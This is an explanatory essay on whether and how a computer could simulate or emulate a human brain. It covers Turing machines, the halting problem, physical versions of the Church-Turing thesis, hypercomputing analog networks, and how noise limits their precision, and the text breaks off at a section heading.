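# Computability, Physical Limits and the Computing Power Needed to Simulate a Brain

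## What it means to compute a brain

An estimate of the brain's computing power is a figure for how powerful a computer would have to be to reproduce a human brain, or to do what one does. Neuroscientists and engineers who hope to copy a brain in software need this figure to know what hardware the copy would run on. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) want it as a benchmark. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who made the classic forecasts, asked when available hardware would match the brain. All of them assume that a computer can work out what a brain does, and that it is possible to estimate how much computation this takes. The theory of computation gives the first assumption an exact meaning.

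### Turing machines and the halting problem

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine meant to capture what a person does when calculating by rule with pencil and paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* defines it as having an endless tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. A fixed table lists, for every pairing of state and symbol, what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next.

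A machine that adds two whole numbers needs four states. It represents a number *n* as a row of *n* + 1 ones, so zero is written as one 1. A single 0 separates the two numbers.

| State | Square holds 0 | Square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | does not occur | write 0, move right, go to B |
| B | write 1, move right, go to C | write 1, move right, stay in B |
| C | write 0, move right, go to D | write 1, move left, stay in C |
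| D | does not occur | write 0, move right, stop |

To add 1 and 2, the machine starts at the left end of 110111. It erases the first 1 and fills the gap between the numbers, which leaves five ones in a row. Then it returns to the left end and erases another 1, leaving four ones, which stand for 3.

A function, in the mathematical sense, pairs each input with one output, as addition pairs 1 and 2 with 3. A function is Turing-computable if some table of this kind produces the right output for every input. The definition deliberately sets no limit on how long the machine runs or how much tape it uses, so some Turing-computable functions cannot be computed in practice because they would need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe.

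Turing also showed that a single universal machine can simulate any other Turing machine if its tape holds a coded copy of that machine's table. Ordinary computers are universal in this sense until they run out of memory. The Church-Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person could calculate by following a fixed procedure. If the thesis is right, no such procedure can compute a function that Turing machines cannot.

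Most functions on whole numbers cannot be computed by any Turing machine. *Computation in Physical Systems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2010) gives the counting argument for this. Each Turing machine is a finite table, so one could in principle put all of them in a single numbered list. The functions on whole numbers form a larger infinity, so no numbered list can include them all.

The best-known uncomputable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program does not always settle the question, because a program that is still going after a year might stop the next day. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual proof by contradiction. It assumes that some procedure H always answers the question correctly.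 We could then write a program Q that takes any program P as input and uses H to determine whether P would halt when given its own text. Q loops forever if H's answer is yes and stops if it is no. Q therefore does the opposite of H's answer when given its own text. This means H is wrong about Q, which contradicts the assumption, so no such H exists.

Hamkins and Nenu found that Turing's 1936 paper contains neither the halting problem nor a proof that it is undecidable, though textbooks usually credit him with this result. The machines in that paper are designed to run forever. Turing did prove an equivalent problem undecidable: whether an arbitrary program will ever print a given symbol. Stephen Kleene published the familiar proof for the halting problem in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958.

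The theorem rules out a single method for deciding whether any given program halts, but it still allows proofs that particular programs halt. It matters for brains because it makes a vague doubt definite. If something that brains do depended on solving the halting problem in general, no program could reproduce it.

Whether a program can reproduce what a brain does is a separate question from whether the brain is a computer. Scientists model rivers, ecosystems and planetary systems on computers, but this does not mean that a river performs computations. Someone who denies that thinking is a kind of computation can still accept that a computer could calculate what a brain will do.

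### Neurons, synapses and how many there are

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, begins its description of the brain with the neuron, a cell specialised for sending and receiving electrical and chemical signals. A neuron keeps a voltage across its outer membrane. Ion channels, which are proteins in that membrane, let charged atoms through when they open. When the voltage reaches a threshold, a set of channels opens and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike, travels along a fibre to the synapses, the junctions with other cells. There it can trigger the release of chemicals that open channels in the next cell and slightly raise or lower that cell's voltage. The size of this effect, which modellers summarise as a synaptic weight, changes with the past activity of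 both cells.

The brain also uses other signals. Some chemicals spread beyond the synapse and affect whole groups of neurons, some cells pass current directly to each other, and the non-neuronal cells called glia may take part in the brain's work. Neuroscientists disagree about how much of this a model has to include.

The number of neurons in the human brain is usually rounded to 100 billion, or 10^11. The more exact-looking figure of 86 billion comes from a 2009 study of four male brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, recalculated the uncertainty and found that four brains only narrow the average to between 73 and 99 billion. The one other count he could find, from five elderly women, suggests 61 to 73 billion. He concludes that nobody really knows the number. The full range spans less than a factor of two, so the uncertainty hardly matters for estimates of computing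 power.

The number of synapses is less certain. Kurzweil assumed about 1,000 connections per neuron, which gives 10^14 synapses, while the physicist Max Tegmark assumed 10,000, which gives 10^15. Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who works on brain-like circuits, used 2.4 × 10^14. The customary range of 10^14 to 10^15 spans a factor of ten.

### Copying the mechanism and matching the performance

In this literature, the distinction between simulating a brain and emulating it goes back to *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap for copying brains in software. It defines a simulation as reproducing a system's outward results, and an emulation as reproducing the internal causes of those results.

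They also give a stricter version. Let the system's state at time *t* be x(t), its next state x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and its output O(t) = g(x(t)). A model with its own states X and rule F simulates the system if, when it starts in a matching state and receives the same inputs, it gives the same outputs to within some tolerance. It emulates the system if F is also the same rule as f once one translates the model's states into the system's.

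*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps this distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent something plausible, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would recall the memory or report that there was none.

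Every emulation reproduces its target at some level of detail. Software that lets a new computer run programs written for an old one reproduces the old machine's memory and processor operations but not the currents in its circuits, and the programs still run. Researchers do not yet know what the brain's equivalent of those currents is, or whether an emulation can leave it out.

Estimates of computing power divide along similar lines. An emulation estimate is the computing power needed to reproduce a brain's mechanisms, and a task estimate is the power needed to perform tasks as well as a brain does. Carlsmith, who wants a task estimate, compares the problem to building a bridge when the only bridge one has seen is an old one nearby. Counting the old bridge's bricks shows how many are enough but not the minimum, because a better design might need far fewer.

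A working emulation would perform the brain's tasks, so the computing power needed to run it is sufficient for those tasks, though perhaps more than they require. Building a system that matches the brain's performance by some other route would not show how much power an emulation needs. In the literature, "the computing power of the brain" can mean the power needed either to emulate the brain or to match its performance, so readers have to check which is meant.

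### Counting operations

Most of these estimates use the floating-point operation, or FLOP, as their unit. A FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s measures speed, the number of these operations per second. A chip that runs at 10^14 FLOP/s for a day performs about 8.6 × 10^18 FLOP. The unit describes the computer's work and does not imply that neurons do arithmetic.

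Running compute is the speed, in FLOP/s, at which a system must calculate to operate. Training compute is the total FLOP needed to produce it. Training compute can be enormous even when running compute is modest. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an older network that sorts pictures into categories. It uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image, and its training took about 10^19 FLOP, a billion times more. At full speed, the chip above would classify an image in a ten-thousandth of a second and complete the training in a little over a day. Training takes so much more computation because it consists largely of running the network on example after example and adjusting its internal settings, while classifying an image takes a single run.

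A FLOP/s figure for the brain is an estimate of running compute, the number of operations a finished system would need to perform each second. The compute needed to produce that system has to be calculated separately.

### From computability to dates

An argument that predicts a date from facts about the brain depends on the answers to several questions, and a wrong answer to any of them can invalidate it.

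The first question is whether a program could compute what a brain does at all. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that brain activity is Turing-computable or, if it is not, that its uncomputable aspects make no functional difference to behaviour. If this assumption were false, a full emulation on an ordinary computer would be impossible, however cheap hardware became, but machines could still match people at every task that did not draw on the uncomputable part.

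Even if every law that governs the brain is computable, simulating a brain may be beyond any computer that people could build. A Turing machine has unlimited time, unlike a real computer. If the number of steps doubles with each component added to a model, 100 components take about 10^30 steps, and simulating 10^11 neurons is infeasible. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of components, 10^11 of them may be manageable. Sandberg and Bostrom also caution that computability does not show feasibility.

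Even if the overhead is small, the modeller still has to choose a level of detail. The choice is safe only where there is scale separation, which means that large-scale behaviour can be predicted without modelling the smaller scales. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has such a level somewhere above the atom, and they accept that emulation would be infeasible if it had none. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still list the necessary level of detail as unresolved. The roundworm *C. elegans* shows how hard the question is to settle. It has 302 neurons, and a map of their connections has existed since 1986, yet Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Models have since reproduced specific behaviours. Without scale separation, emulation would fail, but estimates of the computing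 power needed to perform the brain's tasks would be largely unaffected, because a machine can perform those tasks without copying the brain's chemistry.

Agreeing on the level of detail would not settle how much computing power a simulation needs or ensure that enough is available. A typical estimate multiplies the number of synapses by the average rate of spikes and by the FLOP that each spike through a synapse requires, so an error in any factor produces a proportional error in the total. For models of mammalian brains, Zanichelli and colleagues find that the main hardware bottlenecks are memory and the speed of the connections between chips, so a machine with enough FLOP/s in theory could still fail to run the model.

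Forecasters care most about the last step, from cost to date, but it depends on more than hardware. Carlsmith judged that computers available in 2020 already covered the range of FLOP/s he found most plausible for matching the brain's performance. He did not conclude that machines as capable as people were near, because the software would have to be created first, which in machine learning also means paying for training. An emulation would also need a sufficiently detailed scan of a brain, which more computing power would not provide. However, if there are ways to do what a brain does with much less computation, machines could match it before hardware reaches the brain-based figure.

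## The Church-Turing thesis and its physical versions

Church and Turing's 1936 thesis concerns people who calculate by following rules. It does not address whether a program could compute what a brain does, though many writers on minds and computers have assumed that it settles the question. Decades later, other authors made claims that would cover a brain, and the evidence for those claims is of a different kind.

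### What Church and Turing claimed

In 1936 a "computer" was a person. Thousands of clerks did calculations by hand for businesses and governments. Logicians call the methods that such a clerk follows "effective". The philosopher Jack Copeland, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), gives four conditions for an effective method:

- It consists of a finite number of exact instructions.
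- Anyone who follows it without error reaches the result in finitely many steps.
- A person could carry it out with nothing but paper and pencil.
- It calls for no insight or ingenuity.

Long division meets all four. Turing claimed that if an effective method exists for finding the values of a function, some Turing machine computes that function. The American logician Alonzo Church independently made a corresponding claim about functions whose values can be found by a certain process of repeated substitution. Turing then proved that his definition and Church's cover the same functions.

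Turing defended his claim by analysing how a clerk calculates by rule. The clerk can recognise only finitely many symbols, can look at only a limited number at once, and needs only finitely many "states of mind" to keep track of the work. A Turing machine can reproduce each step the clerk takes. Kurt Gödel objected that the mind keeps developing, so the number of its states might grow without limit. Turing regarded every argument for the thesis as an appeal to intuition. Logicians still accept the thesis, partly because every other attempt to define an effective method precisely has produced the same class of functions.

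None of this is evidence about brains. A brain does not follow written instructions with a pencil when it recognises a face or controls breathing. It is reasonable to assume that a clerk has finitely many states, because a clerk would make mistakes if two states were too alike to tell apart. But Piccinini (2007) points out in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy* that this gives no reason to think people have only finitely many states when they are not calculating. Theoretical neuroscientists usually describe neural mechanisms with continuous quantities, which can take infinitely many values.

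The agreement among definitions is also not evidence about what other physical systems can do, because the definitions all describe what a person can calculate by rote.

### The Church-Turing fallacy

Copeland called a common mistake the "Church-Turing fallacy." People who make it assume that the mind is a mechanism, add the Church-Turing thesis or some theorem of Church or Turing, and conclude that mental capacities are computations, or at least that a Turing machine could simulate them.

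Piccinini thinks the mathematician John von Neumann may have been the first to make it. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had described networks of idealised neurons that can compute whatever a Turing machine can, if they have a tape to write on. Von Neumann argued in 1951 that a suitable network could therefore produce any behaviour that one can describe "completely and unambiguously" in words.

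Piccinini considers two ways to read this. The first assumes that the brain's activity is computation. The Church-Turing thesis then implies that some Turing machine computes the same functions, and McCulloch and Pitts's result implies that one of their networks does too. This argument is sound, but it assumes what von Neumann was trying to show. The second reading drops that assumption, and then the thesis does not apply, because it covers only functions that are computable in the ordinary mathematical sense.

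A complete and unambiguous description can also describe something that isn't computable. The halting problem can be stated exactly in one sentence, but no Turing machine solves it. Piccinini raises this example against the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, who wrote in 1990 that a standard computer with enough memory and time can compute "any rule-governed input–output function".

John Searle made a similar claim in 1992, although he was a leading critic of the idea that running a program could produce a mind. He took Church's thesis to be that a digital computer can simulate anything described precisely enough as a set of steps. From this, he wrote, "it follows trivially" that a computer can simulate the brain's operations. In an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, Copeland replies that Searle has replaced Church's thesis with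 a much stronger one, because a precisely described step might still be impossible for a clerk to carry out. Copeland grants that a Turing machine could exactly simulate any organ whose inner processes are fully described by effectively calculable functions, if the organ's inputs are also computable. He considers it an open question whether a finished neuroscience will need any other kind of function.

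Piccinini even found the fallacy in print under his own name, as he recounts in a blog post, *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?* His entry on artificial intelligence in a 2006 encyclopedia of the philosophy of science says that if Turing's thesis is correct, computers can perform any computation and can reproduce mental processes. His manuscript had said this in two fairly uncontroversial sentences, which made the claim about mental processes depend also on McCulloch and Pitts being right to regard those processes as computations. After he submitted the manuscript, the sentences were merged and that condition was dropped, and he never saw proofs.

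### Gandy on machines and Deutsch on physical systems

In 1980 the logician Robin Gandy distinguished Turing's thesis from the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever any machine can calculate. He called the second claim Thesis M and saw that it could not be true without restrictions. He noted, for instance, that it fails for some machines that exploit the lack of an upper limit on speed in Newtonian mechanics.

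Copeland's accelerating Turing machine shows that a computer with no speed limit could determine whether any program halts. The machine takes one moment for its first step, half a moment for its second, a quarter for its third, and so on, completing infinitely many steps within two moments. To test a program, it writes 0 on a chosen square and starts simulating the program. If the simulated program halts, the machine changes the 0 to 1. After two moments, the square holds the right answer. The description of this machine contains no contradiction, so if nobody can build one, the reason must be physical.

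Gandy therefore limited his argument to discrete, deterministic machines, which change in separate steps and whose present state determines the next one. He also assumed that the parts of a machine have a minimum size and come in a limited number of basic types, and that signals have a maximum speed, so each change depends only on conditions nearby. Gandy proved that a Turing machine can calculate anything that a device meeting these conditions can. Roughly, a part can have only finitely many kinds of surroundings, so a finite set of rules covers every possible change. A Turing machine can apply those rules to one part after another, even if the real parts all change at once.

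The proof leaves open whether every discrete, deterministic machine meets Gandy's conditions. Copeland's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists exceptions, including some systems whose parts do not work in step. Gandy excluded machines that work with continuous quantities, which limits what his result can show about brains, because standard models of a neuron include a continuously varying voltage. One could instead apply the theorem to a discrete, deterministic model of the brain, but one would then have to show that the model is faithful to the brain.

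The physicist David Deutsch went further in 1985 and dropped the restriction to machines. His principle is that a universal computing machine "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system, including rivers and brains as well as computers. Stephen Wolfram published a similar thesis the same year. Deutsch pointed out that a Turing machine could not satisfy his principle, because a system in classical physics has a continuous range of possible states and a Turing machine does not. He proposed a universal quantum computer instead and asserted, without proof, that it would satisfy the principle.

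If Deutsch is right, a quantum computer could perfectly simulate a brain, provided that a brain is finitely realisable in his sense. It does not follow that an ordinary computer could do so. However, Ziegler (2008) notes in *Physically-Relativized Church-Turing Hypotheses* that a Turing machine can simulate a standard quantum computer with finitely many quantum bits, though perhaps exponentially more slowly. This slowdown matters for the extended Church-Turing thesis, which is about efficiency. Some critics, such as Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, reject Deutsch's principle altogether.

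### The modest, bold and super-bold theses

"The physical Church-Turing thesis" can now mean several claims. Piccinini distinguished a modest version from a bold one. In *Physical Computability Theses*, Copeland and Shagrir restated both and examined a third, which they call super-bold.

| Thesis | Claim | What it would imply about simulating a brain |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | Every function that a physical computing system computes is Turing-computable. | Nothing, unless the brain is a computing system. If it is, a Turing machine can compute the same functions. |
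| Bold | A universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. | A Turing machine can simulate a brain as accurately as anyone specifies. |
| Super-bold | Every physical aspect of every physical system's behaviour is Turing-computable. | A Turing machine can simulate a brain and also answer every question about its physical behaviour, including its whole future. |

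The super-bold thesis entails the bold one, which entails the modest one. A counterexample to the modest thesis would therefore refute all three.

**The modest thesis** applies only to mechanisms that compute, such as laptops, and not to others, such as stomachs. Nobody has built a device that solves the halting problem, which supports the thesis. Piccinini finds little evidence that people could build and use a hypercomputer, a machine that computes something no Turing machine can. The theoretical designs need exotic conditions, such as unusual spacetimes, and he sees little reason to think that neural mechanisms have access to them.

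The main objection is that physics may permit such a machine somewhere, even if no one could build it. Even Copeland and Shagrir disagree about what counts as computing. Copeland argues that a digital computer with a source of true randomness could be a counterexample to the modest thesis, because it could produce an endless sequence that no Turing machine can. Shagrir replies that the computer would not be computing that sequence. For brains, the modest thesis implies only that if they compute, they are not hypercomputers.

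**The bold thesis** matters most for emulation because it applies to a brain whether or not the brain computes. It avoids Deutsch's problem with continuous quantities because it requires accuracy only to a specified degree. No Turing machine can hold all the digits of two arbitrary real numbers, but given each number to within 0.0005, it can calculate their sum to within 0.001, and more precise inputs give a more accurate sum.

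Ziegler gives the usual argument for a claim of this kind. Physicists describe a system with differential equations, which a computer solves approximately in small time steps, and this has worked for a great many systems. Copeland and Shagrir add that the known laws of physics mostly give rise to functions that are computable in this approximate sense. This evidence is inductive and comes from systems that scientists have managed to model, which do not yet include a human brain.

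One of the main objections is randomness. Church showed in 1940 that no Turing machine can compute an infinite sequence that is truly random. If some physical system could produce random digits forever, the bold thesis would be false. Copeland and Shagrir conclude that nobody knows whether any of the three theses is true. They think that, even if the universe is deterministic, the most one can say for the bold and super-bold versions is that there is no decisive evidence against them yet.

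Piccinini raises a different objection, that using the bold thesis to show that the mind is computational would be a "Pyrrhic victory". The thesis applies to every physical system, so it cannot explain what is special about minds. This is a serious problem for a theory of the mind, but not for simulating a brain.

### Simulation and questions about the whole future

**The super-bold thesis** goes beyond simulation because it also covers questions about a system that have no time limit. The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky gave the example of whether the solar system is stable. A program might calculate where every planet will be on any date, as accurately as anyone likes, and still not show whether the planets will stay within some fixed distance of each other forever, because they could move farther apart after the last date it has calculated.

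The physicist Cristopher Moore designed a system in which a particle bounces between flat and parabolic mirrors inside a square. The mirrors are arranged so that the particle's path reproduces the steps of a universal Turing machine. One region of the square corresponds to the machine's halting state, so the particle enters that region only if the machine halts. A program can follow the particle from one bounce to the next, but no algorithm can determine for every starting position whether the particle will ever enter the region, even if the position is known exactly.

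The example does not refute the super-bold thesis, because it may be physically impossible to build such a system. The particle's position has to store everything on the machine's tape. Pitowsky calculated that predicting the position after *k* rounds to within half the square's width requires knowing the starting position to within 2^−(k+1) of that width. For 20 rounds, that is about one part in two million. For 100 rounds, it is about 4 × 10^−31, which is far smaller than an atomic nucleus if the square is one metre wide. Copeland and Shagrir observe that the super-bold thesis can be true only if the universe cannot supply unlimited memory, because otherwise one could build a universal Turing machine, and its halting behaviour would be a counterexample.

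An emulation would not have to answer questions of this kind. One can find out what a brain will do in the next hour, or the next eighty years, by simulating it accurately enough over that period. Undecidable questions could include whether an immortal brain with unlimited memory would ever settle into a repeating cycle. A proof that no algorithm can answer that question would refute the super-bold thesis, but it would not affect how well the simulation runs.

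### The argument that a computer can simulate a brain

The reasoning that people often attribute to Church and Turing can be repaired by using the bold thesis in place of theirs:

1. A brain is a finite physical system.
2. A universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. (This is the empirical premise.)
3. Therefore, a universal Turing machine can simulate a brain to any specified degree of accuracy.

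The conclusion follows from the premises, and hardly anyone in this debate disputes the first premise. The second is the bold thesis, whose truth depends on the laws of nature. Piccinini quotes two philosophers who argue this way. Vann McGee uses Church's thesis in place of the second premise, which is the Church-Turing fallacy. David Chalmers appeals to the computability of the laws of physics, which is at least the right kind of claim. Piccinini complains that neither makes clear what "simulate" means. A weather program approximates the atmosphere, while a universal Turing machine reproduces another machine's computation exactly. If any approximation counts, however poor, it is trivially true that a computer can simulate every physical system, so the conclusion is informative only if it specifies a standard of accuracy.

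The second premise is also stronger than the argument needs. Ziegler proposes that any claim about what nature can compute should name the physical theory it relies on, because the answer can change from one theory to another. Classical mechanics, for example, allows a solid comb with infinitely many teeth that encode the answers to the halting problem, but real matter is made of atoms and could not form one. For emulation, the relevant theory is the one that describes the processes that affect a brain's behaviour. An uncomputable process near a black hole would refute the bold thesis, but it would not show that neurons do anything uncomputable.

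Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap for brain emulation relies on a version of this argument. They call the physical Church-Turing thesis "the basis for brain emulation" and define it as the claim that a Turing machine can compute every physically computable function. They reason that if brain activity is a function that brains physically compute, a Turing machine should be able to compute it too. Their definition resembles the modest thesis, which applies to the brain only if the brain is a computing system. If every physical process counts as computing, the argument doesn't need that condition, but the thesis becomes a bold one. They also describe the original Church-Turing thesis as the claim that a Turing machine can emulate any other Turing machine. That claim is Turing's theorem about universal machines, and Piccinini notes that people often confuse the two.

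These problems matter less than they might because the roadmap allows for uncomputable brain activity that makes no functional difference to behaviour, and so needs a weaker claim than the bold thesis. Sandberg and Bostrom do not require unlimited accuracy either. They note that a system of just three neurons can be chaotic, so tiny differences at the start grow until the model no longer matches the original. They suggest a model may be good enough if its errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, since it would then behave in a way the original might have.

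Their warning that a computable process may still not be feasible to compute also applies to the bold thesis, which sets no limit on steps or memory. The roadmap therefore lists "simulation tractability" as a separate assumption, meaning that a computer people could realistically build could run the model at the chosen level of detail.

Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that attempts to emulate a brain could test whether brain activity is computable. If it is not, models built from accurate data should differ greatly from real brains. However, a failure would be hard to interpret, because a model that left out some important but computable chemistry could fail in the same way.

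## Continuous quantities, noise and uncomputable physics

Uncomputable physics would be an obstacle to simulating a brain only if it occurred in the brain and affected behaviour. People who suspect that it does often point out that voltages and chemical concentrations vary continuously, while a Turing machine works with discrete symbols. Sandberg and Bostrom were surprised by how often they met this doubt, even about simple neural systems.

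A program can approximate continuous quantities, so continuity alone is not an obstacle. Szudzik (2012), in *Is Turing's Thesis the Consequence of a More General Physical Principle?*, notes that the logician Georg Kreisel suggested that the universe may be both continuous and computable.

Hypercomputation therefore needs some further resource. Ord's *Hypercomputation* surveys ten designs for machines that would compute things a Turing machine cannot, using resources such as infinite memory, infinitely many steps and a source of uncomputable information. Ord thinks the fact that nobody has built one shows at most that the problem is very difficult, not that the designs are impossible, so each design has to be judged by what it would require of physics.

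### An uncomputable problem inside one number

The design closest to a brain is a neural network. Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, studied networks with a fixed number of units, each holding a value between 0 and 1. At every step, each unit multiplies the values it receives by fixed weights, adds them up with a constant, and clips the total:

x_i(t+1) = σ( Σ_j a_ij x_j(t) + Σ_j b_ij u_j(t) + c_i )

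Here the x's are the units' values, the u's are the inputs, and σ turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. The inputs and outputs are strings of 0s and 1s. If all the weights are rational numbers, these networks can compute exactly what Turing machines can. If even one weight may be any real number, some networks can solve problems that no Turing machine can.

A simplified version of the construction numbers all programs and uses a weight whose *n*th base-nine digit after the point is 4 if program *n* halts and 2 if it runs forever. If programs 1 and 4 halt and programs 2 and 3 do not, the weight begins 0.4224. Multiplying it by nine gives 4.224…, whose whole part is the answer for program 1. Removing the whole part leaves 0.224…, and multiplying by nine again gives 2.24…, whose whole part is the answer for program 2. A network that repeats this *n* times has the answer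 for program *n*.

The units cannot simply cut off the whole part of a number, because that operation jumps suddenly as the number passes from just below 4 to 4, and the units' response has no jumps. Siegelmann and Sontag solved this by using only even digits. Numbers that begin with 2 and numbers that begin with 4 then have a wide gap between them, and the network never has to tell apart two numbers that are almost equal. If *v* is nine times the weight, the sum

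σ(v) − σ(v−1) + σ(v−2) − … + σ(v−8)

removes the whole part. For 4.224…, the first four terms are 1 − 1 + 1 − 1, which cancel, the fifth is 0.224…, and the rest are zero.

Their full construction stores circuits of logic gates in the weight instead of yes-or-no answers, with one circuit for each possible input length. The list of circuits need not follow any rule. A network of roughly 1,000 units reads out the right circuit and runs it, and all the remaining weights are fractions. For any yes-or-no question about strings of 0s and 1s, some network of this kind can compute the answer, though the time it needs may grow exponentially with the length of the input. This includes the question of whether the program that a string describes will halt.

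These answers are already in the weight, so the network does not work them out. Nobody could set the weight correctly without first solving the halting problem. Ziegler raises the same difficulty about his comb with infinitely many teeth. He says one could only hope to find such a comb, perhaps left behind by aliens. *Computational Power of Neural Networks* (Balcázar, Gavaldà and Siegelmann, 1997) shows exactly how a network's power depends on how much information its weights contain.

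Cabessa and Siegelmann (2014) argued that a network can gain the same power without any infinitely precise weight if its weights change as it runs, even if each weight only switches between two values. This sounds more like biology, since synapses change. However, the result allows any pattern of changes. If a Turing machine could generate the pattern, it could also simulate the network, so the uncomputable information must come from the timing of the changes.

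### Why every step needs more digits

Each multiplication by nine also multiplies any error in the weight by nine. To read the 20th answer, the network needs a weight accurate to about one part in 10^19, and to read the 1,000th, about one part in 10^954.

Siegelmann and Sontag proved a general version of this. Let *L* be the number of units plus the number of inputs plus one, and let *W* be one more than the size of the largest weight. An error grows by at most a factor of *LW* per step, so by at most (*LW*)^*T* in *T* steps. The output can still be clearly read as 0 or 1 if the final error is below one quarter. About *T* log₂(*LW*) bits of each number, plus a few more, are therefore enough, and each further step adds about log₂(*LW*) bits.

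A network with rounded weights therefore gives the same outputs as the original for any chosen number of steps, if the rounding is fine enough. Siegelmann and Sontag compare this to a mass on a spring, whose motion depends on the spring's stiffness and on friction. Over any limited period, fractions can replace the true values of these constants without changing the kind of motion. The remaining digits matter only over unlimited time.

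A brain has a limited lifetime, so even a brain that worked like one of these networks would have a computable counterpart that behaved identically until death. The counterpart might need enormous computing resources. At 1,000 steps per second, 80 years is about 2.5 × 10^12 steps, and the strength of every simulated synapse would have to be stored to trillions of digits. The real synapses would need the same precision, which is hard to believe.

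### What noise does to the extra power

Siegelmann and Sontag acknowledged that their work might be irrelevant to cognition because neurons are often thought to be imprecise. In its defence, they suggested that the limit on precision might only be a limit on what observers can measure, and noted that the networks' inputs and outputs are 0s and 1s anyway. This defence is weak because noise changes the extra digits themselves, rather than just hiding them from observers.

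Maass and Orponen proved in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* that even an arbitrarily small amount of noise reduces an analog network to the power of a finite automaton, which is a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape. In their model, noise shifts the network's state at random after each step, and the network must still give the right answer with a probability above one half by some fixed margin. A finite automaton can check whether a string contains an even number of 1s, since it has to store only "odd" or "even", but it can't check whether the brackets in a string of any length match, because it may need to keep track of any number of open ones. This limit holds even if the network has unlimited time and arbitrary real weights.

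Roughly, if two states are close enough, noise spreads them over almost the same range of possible states, and no later step can reliably distinguish them. The network's values stay between fixed limits, so it can have only finitely many reliably distinguishable states.

The theorem also covers networks of noisy spiking neurons, where a neuron's state is the times of its recent spikes, for instance up to 15 spikes in the last 30 milliseconds. The theorem requires noise that spreads every continuous quantity smoothly over a range of values. A believer in neural hypercomputation could therefore look for a continuous quantity in the brain that noise doesn't affect, but nobody has a good candidate.

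Under many realistic kinds of noise, a network cannot even do everything that a finite automaton can. Maass and Sontag, in *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions cannot recognize arbitrary regular languages*, considered bell-curve noise, which always has some chance of moving a value a long way. Any stored fact can therefore be lost at any step, so the network cannot remember the first symbol of an arbitrarily long string with fixed reliability. But Maass and Orponen showed that if the noise never exceeds a small enough limit, some network can match any given finite automaton without error.

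Noise destroys the digits far after the decimal point in a weight, which gave these networks their extra power. These results do not imply that brains are weak computers, because they concern inputs of unlimited length, and an ordinary computer with a fixed amount of memory is also, strictly speaking, a finite automaton. A Turing machine can do everything a finite automaton can, which is what matters for emulation.

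### How many bits a voltage carries

Suppose the voltage across a neuron's membrane varies over a range of 100 millivolts (mV), with random fluctuations of about 1 mV. Voltages that differ by less than 1 mV are then hard to tell apart, so one reading can distinguish about 100 levels, which is about 7 bits (log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6). If the noise is only 0.1 mV, there are about 1,000 levels, or 10 bits. A base-nine digit takes about 3.2 bits, so a weight stored at either precision would hold the answers for only two or three programs.

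A simulation has to round the voltage too, and Sandberg and Bostrom give a rule for comparing the rounding error with natural noise. If a program stores a signal with *M* bits, the ratio of signal to rounding error is about 20 log₁₀(2^*M*) decibels, or 6 decibels per bit. Twenty decibels is a factor of ten in size, so the noise in the example is 40 to 60 decibels below the full range of the signal.

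| Bits stored | Levels | Gap between levels over 100 mV | Signal to rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.4 mV | 48 decibels |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1 mV | 60 decibels |
| 16 | 65,536 | 0.0015 mV | 96 decibels |
| 24 | 16.8 million | 0.000006 mV | 144 decibels |

The standard 32-bit floating-point format has 24 bits of precision, so its rounding steps would be more than 10,000 times smaller than the quieter noise in the example.

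Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that a simulation can fairly easily keep its rounding errors below the brain's natural noise, which comes from unreliable synapses, heat and electrical interference. They put the background noise in recordings of the electric field in brain tissue at tens of microvolts. They put the energy of thermal noise at about 4.2 × 10^−21 joules and argue that a model can ignore smaller energy differences, except in parts of the brain isolated from their surroundings or in processes too fast for heat to disturb.

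They also doubt that any brain structure could have unlimited precision even without noise. Brains consist of atoms with discrete energy levels, and space and time may be discrete at the smallest scales. Physicists have derived a limit, the Bekenstein bound, on how much information can fit into a finite region with finite energy.

This argument is strong against hypercomputation but does not show that 10 bits are enough for every quantity in a model. Rounding errors smaller than the noise are harmless if they behave like noise and tend to cancel out, but they can do harm if they always go in the same direction. For example, if a synaptic weight between 0 and 1 is stored with 8 bits, neighbouring values are about 0.004 apart. If learning raises the weight by 0.001 at a time and the program rounds to the nearest stored value after each change, the weight never moves, although it should have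 risen by 0.5 after 500 changes. More bits would solve the problem, and so would rounding up or down at random with suitable probabilities.

### A computable wave with an uncomputable future

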